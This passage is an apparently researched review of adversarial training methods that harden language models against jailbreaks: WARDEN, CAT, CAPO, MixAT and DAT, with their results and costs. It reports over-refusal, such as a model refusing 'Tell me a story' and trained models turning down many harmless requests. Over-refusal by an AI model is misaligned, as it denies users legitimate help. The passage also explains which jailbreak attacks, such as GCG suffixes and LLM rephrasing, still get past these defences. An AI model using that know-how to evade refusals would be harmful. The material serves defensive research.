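ARMOR's weights depend only on the losses of the attacked examples, so the same reweighting can be added to attacks on text. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026) did this with WARDEN, which they describe in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*. Two of them, Birrell and Ebrahimi, had earlier developed ARMOR for images. With language models, the attacker wants a harmful answer instead of a wrong label. Developers train chat models to refuse requests for such answers, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets around the refusal.

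### Why searching over tokens is slow

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An attacker can swap one token for another but can't change a token by a small amount, so PGD doesn't apply directly. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ possible 20-token suffixes to add to a request. GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), a common suffix attack, uses gradients to guide the search but still has to try many candidates.

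R2D2, an early adversarial training method for language models, trains on GCG suffixes. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) reports that R2D2 needs 2,565 forward and 5 backward passes for each adversarial example. On one GPU, a single R2D2 update of Mistral-7B took 1,568 seconds for a batch of 256 prompts, or about six seconds per prompt.

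### Attacking the embeddings instead

A language model's first layer turns each token into an embedding, a vector of numbers. Embeddings can change by small amounts, so Xhonneux and colleagues attack them with PGD. Their method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), takes ten gradient steps that shift the embeddings of a harmful request to make a given harmful answer more likely. Each shift is at most 5% to 10% of the average embedding's length. CAT then updates the model to make the harmful answer less likely and a stock refusal more likely. It also trains on ordinary conversations to keep the model helpful. An update on 64 prompts took 3.2 seconds, about 1/120 of R2D2's time per prompt.

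Their second method, CAPO, needs no ordinary conversations. Let x be the request, x′ the request with shifted embeddings, p the model in training and p₀ the original model. CAPO computes the margin

m = log [p(refusal | x′) / p₀(refusal | x)] − log [p(harmful answer | x′) / p₀(harmful answer | x)]

and minimizes (m − 1/(2β))², which pulls the margin towards a fixed target. (Both papers print this loss with a minus sign in front, evidently a slip, since minimizing it would push the margin away from the target.)

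A shifted embedding usually matches no token, so nobody could type the attacks the model trains on. Robustness to these attacks carries over to real prompts to some extent. Xhonneux and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG, although the p-value they report, 0.0075, fits a comparison of only about four models. Fu and Wang (2026) offer a theoretical reason in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*. For a simplified linear transformer, they prove an upper bound on the error under input attacks, and the bound falls as training allows larger embedding shifts. Part of the bound doesn't shrink, so the bound explains the direction of the effect better than its size.

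The protection is much weaker against rephrased requests. Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025), in *MixAT*, ran seven attacks on a CAT version of Zephyr-7B. Four of them, including GCG and the plain request, succeeded on at most 5% of 40 harmful requests. The other three, which use a language model to rephrase the request, succeeded on 40% to 42.5%. MixAT therefore rephrases about half of the training requests before it shifts their embeddings. With this change, at least one attack succeeded on 15% of the requests, down from 70%.

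### A KL ball around the batch

CAT, CAPO and MixAT all average the losses of the attacked prompts in a batch. WARDEN replaces this average with the worst case over a KL ball of radius δ around the batch, and leaves the attack itself unchanged. It also adds a small KL penalty of strength κ. The dual is to

minimize over λ ≥ 0: λδ + η log of the average of exp(L/η), where η = λ + κ.

The second term is the log-mean-exp objective. A smaller λ concentrates its weights more on the hardest prompts, and κ keeps η from reaching zero. With a radius of 0.1 and 64 prompts in a batch, the weight of the hardest prompt can rise from 1.6% to at most 9.7%. In the CAT and MixAT versions, the ordinary conversations keep equal weights.

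One version of WARDEN learns λ by gradient steps alongside the model's parameters. The other solves for λ by bisection at every update, as Ghosh and colleagues did for clean data. Bisection looks for the λ at which the slope of the dual, δ minus the KL divergence of the current weights, is zero. If the weights stay inside the ball even at λ = 0, the solver returns zero.

The next table shows the weight of the hardest of four prompts, with δ and κ both equal to 0.1.

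| Losses | λ fixed at 5 | λ from bisection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 1, 1, 3 | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.3 | 0.26 | 0.46 |
| 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.29 |

With a fixed λ, the reweighting fades as the losses fall. Bisection keeps the weights equally sharp until η gets close to κ.

A prompt can have a high CAPO loss without being dangerous. With β = 0.25, the target margin is 2, so prompts with margins of −1 and 5 both have a loss of 9. WARDEN gives them the same weight, although on the second the model already favours refusal more strongly than the target requires.

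### Results on four models

Zhang and colleagues tested WARDEN on four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, all from 2023 or 2024 and far smaller than today's leading models. They used 40 harmful requests from the public HarmBench collection and four types of attack: the plain request, jailbreak templates written by people, an automated prompt search called AutoDAN, and GCG. They measured utility with three multiple-choice tests and 40 simple harmless queries.

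The table gives the attack success rate, averaged over the four attacks, and the share of harmless queries the model answered. "Base" is the method without reweighting.

| Model and base method | Attack success: base (%) | Learned λ (%) | Bisection (%) | Harmless queries answered: base (%) | Learned λ (%) | Bisection (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zephyr-7B, CAT | 7.50 | 3.88 | 6.25 | 90 | 100 | 97.5 |
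| Zephyr-7B, CAPO | 22.62 | 19.75 | 12.13 | 97.5 | 55 | 47.5 |
| Zephyr-7B, MixAT | 1.25 | 0 | – | 97.5 | 100 | – |
| Mistral-7B, CAT | 10.00 | 5.62 | 5.75 | 100 | 95 | 95 |
| Mistral-7B, CAPO | 44.12 | 38.63 | 20.63 | 97.5 | 95 | 95 |
| Llama-2-7B, CAT | 10.63 | 7.75 | 6.50 | 97.5 | 97.5 | 97.5 |
| Llama-2-7B, CAPO | 0 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 85 | 97.5 | 97.5 |
| Llama-3-8B, CAT | 6.25 | 0 | 4.50 | 100 | 65 | 100 |
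| Llama-3-8B, MixAT | 3.13 | 1.25 | – | 90 | 100 | – |

The best result is for CAPO on Mistral-7B, where bisection more than halved the attack success rate. Average utility barely changed, from 73.79% to 74.05%. With 40 requests, each one changes an attack's score by 2.5 points, except for the human-written templates, whose scores change in steps of half a point. The number of plain requests that worked fell from 27 to 13, and the number of successful GCG attacks fell from 22 to 11. The choice of requests alone is unlikely to explain changes this large, but they could depend on the training run, and the results have no error bars.

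On Zephyr-7B, bisection also nearly halved CAPO's attack success rate, to 12.13%, but the model answered only 19 of the 40 harmless queries, down from 39. Replacing a random 51% of the plain CAPO model's answers with refusals would leave about as many harmless queries answered and lower its attack success rate to about 11%. So on this model, WARDEN was no better than random refusal at separating harmful requests from harmless ones.

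The gains over CAT and MixAT are smaller, and most come from fewer successful GCG attacks. On Mistral-7B, the learned version reduced successful GCG attacks on CAT from 13 to 7. Two copies of the same baseline can differ by more than this. On Llama-3-8B, GCG succeeded on nine requests against the CAT model that Zhang and colleagues trained, but on only one against a CAT model released by others. The released model's average attack success rate was 1.25%, lower than the 4.50% for CAT with bisection, though it answered fewer harmless queries (85%). For MixAT, the only baselines are released models.

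The tests also leave out the rephrasing attacks that worked best against CAT. A low average over these four attacks can therefore hide a serious weakness, as it did for the CAT version of Zephyr-7B in the tests by Dékány and colleagues.

### How much the radius and λ matter

Zhang and colleagues varied the radius for CAPO with bisection on Mistral-7B. Utility changed little, but attack success was lowest at a radius of about 0.1 and rose at larger values, perhaps because a few prompts then dominated each update. In the main experiments, they chose a radius between 0.05 and 0.8 for each model and method, while the baselines kept their published settings. CAPO's settings, β and the limit on embedding shifts, also trade robustness against utility, so a fairer comparison would tune those too.

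The treatment of λ made a larger difference on the same model:

| Treatment of λ | Average attack success (%) |
| --- | --- |
| No reweighting (plain CAPO) | 44.1 |
| Fixed at 5 | 53.6 |
| Learned, starting at 5 | 36.9 |
| Solved by bisection | 20.6 |

Zhang and colleagues attribute this pattern to how well each version adapts λ to the batch. That may explain the result for bisection, which quickly moved to much smaller values of λ, but it is less convincing for the gap between the fixed and learned versions. The published learning rate for λ on this model is 0.001, and the slope of the dual is never greater than the radius of 0.1. Over the 360 updates of the original CAPO recipe, plain gradient steps starting from λ = 5 would therefore keep λ between 4.96 and about 6.5.

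The two versions thus had similar objectives, but their attack success rates differed by 17 points. Variation between training runs is a likely reason, and it would also make the gain from bisection uncertain. Success rates can also vary when the same attack is repeated on the same model. Dékany and colleagues ran one rephrasing attack three times on a CAT model, and its success rate ranged from 5% to 42.5%. GCG and AutoDAN varied much less on that model.

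### Over-refusal

A model over-refuses when it turns down harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, argue that training on harmful prompts teaches a model to react to all of their wording, including the harmless parts. Xhonneux and colleagues saw a clear case in the R2D2 model, which refused "Tell me a story" but complied when they asked politely. It also complied with politely worded harmful requests. To detect this problem, Xhonneux and colleagues used 40 harmless queries that copy the commanding style of HarmBench, and Zhang and colleagues reused them.

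Over-refusal also follows ordinary safety training. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) reports that, after fine-tuning, two models resisted more than 90% of attacks but rejected over 20% of prompts that only looked toxic.

Concentrating on hard prompts can make over-refusal worse. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) measured how often each of 5,000 jailbreak prompts led a model to give a harmful answer. They then fine-tuned the model on either the hardest half of the prompts that sometimes worked or a random half. Both times they added an equal number of harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks. The last two columns of the table show how often the models refused such harmless prompts in two test sets.

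| Model and training prompts | Attack success (%) | Refusals, first set (%) | Refusals, second set (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B, random half | 7.9 | 30.0 | 39.8 |
| Llama-3-8B, hardest half | 5.1 | 49.0 | 51.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, random half | 6.8 | 52.4 | 54.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, hardest half | 3.4 | 66.2 | 72.5 |

Choosing the hardest prompts lowered attack success by about three points and raised refusals of harmless prompts by 11 to 19 points. This method uses neither embedding attacks nor a KL ball, so WARDEN may behave differently, but the trade-off resembles the one on Zephyr-7B. Without harmless prompts in training, refusals reached 74% to 94%. CAPO trains on no harmless prompts, which may have contributed to the Zephyr result. But CAT trains on ordinary conversations, and its learned version on Llama-3-8B still answered only 65% of harmless queries.

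The 40 queries also miss much of the over-refusal. The released CAT version of Zephyr-7B answered 97.5% of them, but only 50.8% of the 250 harmless requests in XSTest, a test for over-refusal. Multiple-choice tests can also miss a loss of quality in longer answers. Fu and Wang had a judge model compare Mistral-7B's answers with those of an older reference model. The share of Mistral-7B's answers that the judge preferred, adjusted for length, fell from 90.96% to 15.76% after CAT, though results for other models were less extreme. WARDEN's stable utility on Mistral-7B therefore needs confirmation on XSTest and a test of free-form answers.

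*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) instead proposes training models to reason through the unsafe readings of an ambiguous prompt without letting those readings determine the answer.

### Run time

Zhang and colleagues say that WARDEN uses an amount of compute comparable to the methods it extends. The claim is plausible because WARDEN, like ARMOR, needs only losses that the update already computes. However, they give no training times for individual methods, only a total of at least 1,162 GPU hours for all their experiments.

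Fu and Wang's variant of CAT, a rough point of comparison, adds a penalty on the singular values of the whole embedding matrix. The penalty should take more computation than WARDEN's weights, and it raised training time on Mistral-7B by 13%, from 933 to 1,052 seconds. Tuning WARDEN probably takes more computation than the weights do, since each setting of the radius and κ that a developer tries requires another training run.

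The choice of attack affects the training cost far more than the reweighting does. Dékány and colleagues estimated the cost of complete training runs on Zephyr-7B, taking the figures for R2D2 from its developers.

| Method | GPUs | Training time | Estimated cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R2D2 | 8 A100 | 16 h | $192 |
| CAT | 2 A100 | 6 h 40 min | $20 |
| MixAT | 2 A100 | 4 h | $11 |
| MixAT | 1 H200 | 2 h 5 min | $11 |
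| MixAT with some GCG prompts | 1 H200 | 16 h | $80 |

R2D2 used about ten times as many GPU hours as CAT, a much smaller difference than the 299-fold reduction in compute that Xhonneux and colleagues report. MixAT finished sooner than CAT because it ran 300 updates instead of 760, although each update took about 50% longer. Using GCG for only a tenth of MixAT's prompts made training take almost eight times as long.

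### Prompts that the training data leave out

A KL ball around a batch only allows the prompts in that batch to be reweighted. Shifting the embeddings covers a small neighbourhood of each prompt, but a translation or past-tense version of the same request may lie far outside it. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, argue that such simple changes still break adversarially trained models because the training prompts cover too little of the language people use. Neither a better worst-case search around each training prompt nor a better weighting of the prompts solves this problem. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that reweighting the attacks seen in training doesn't guarantee robustness to very different ones.

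Hu and colleagues generate new prompts instead, in a method they call distributional adversarial training (DAT). They use a diffusion language model, which learns prompts and answers jointly and can therefore sample varied prompts that fit a given harmful answer. For each type of harmful behaviour, they sample 1,000 prompts, keep the 16 that work best against the model being trained, and run CAT's embedding attack on those.

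WARDEN was tested on 100 harmful requests with five attacks, one of which also uses prompts from a diffusion model. A request counts as broken if any attack succeeds.

| Training method | Llama-3-8B: requests broken (%) | XSTest requests answered (%) | Qwen2.5-14B: requests broken (%) | XSTest requests answered (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No adversarial training | 100 | 66.0 | 100 | 74.8 |
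| CAT | 88 | 46.4 | 93 | 54.4 |
| MixAT with GCG prompts | 77 | 45.6 | 75 | 38.8 |
| DAT | 36 | 46.4 | 18 | 46.4 |

DAT more than halved the share of requests on which an attack succeeded, but it refused harmless requests about as often as the other methods. The comparison favours DAT, because the most successful attack generates its prompts the same way DAT's training does. On Llama-3-8B, none of the other four attacks succeeded on more than 13% of requests against CAT, 4% against MixAT or 8% against DAT. Testing DAT on translated or past-tense requests, the examples that motivated it, would better show whether the gap has narrowed.

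Hu and colleagues also prove that, for a loss between −M and M, the worst-case loss on generated prompts differs from the loss on real ones by at most 2Mτ, where τ is the average total variation distance between the generated and real prompts for a harmful answer. For long texts, τ may well be close to 1. The bound is then uninformative, because two averages of such a loss cannot differ by more than 2M anyway.

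WARDEN changes only how the losses are combined, so a developer could also apply it to DAT's prompts. Hu and colleagues' results suggest that hard prompts are worth emphasizing when they are also new. When two models complied equally with harmless requests, the one trained on the 16 most effective generated prompts per behaviour resisted 78% of the diffusion-based attacks, while the one trained on the 16 least effective resisted 39%.
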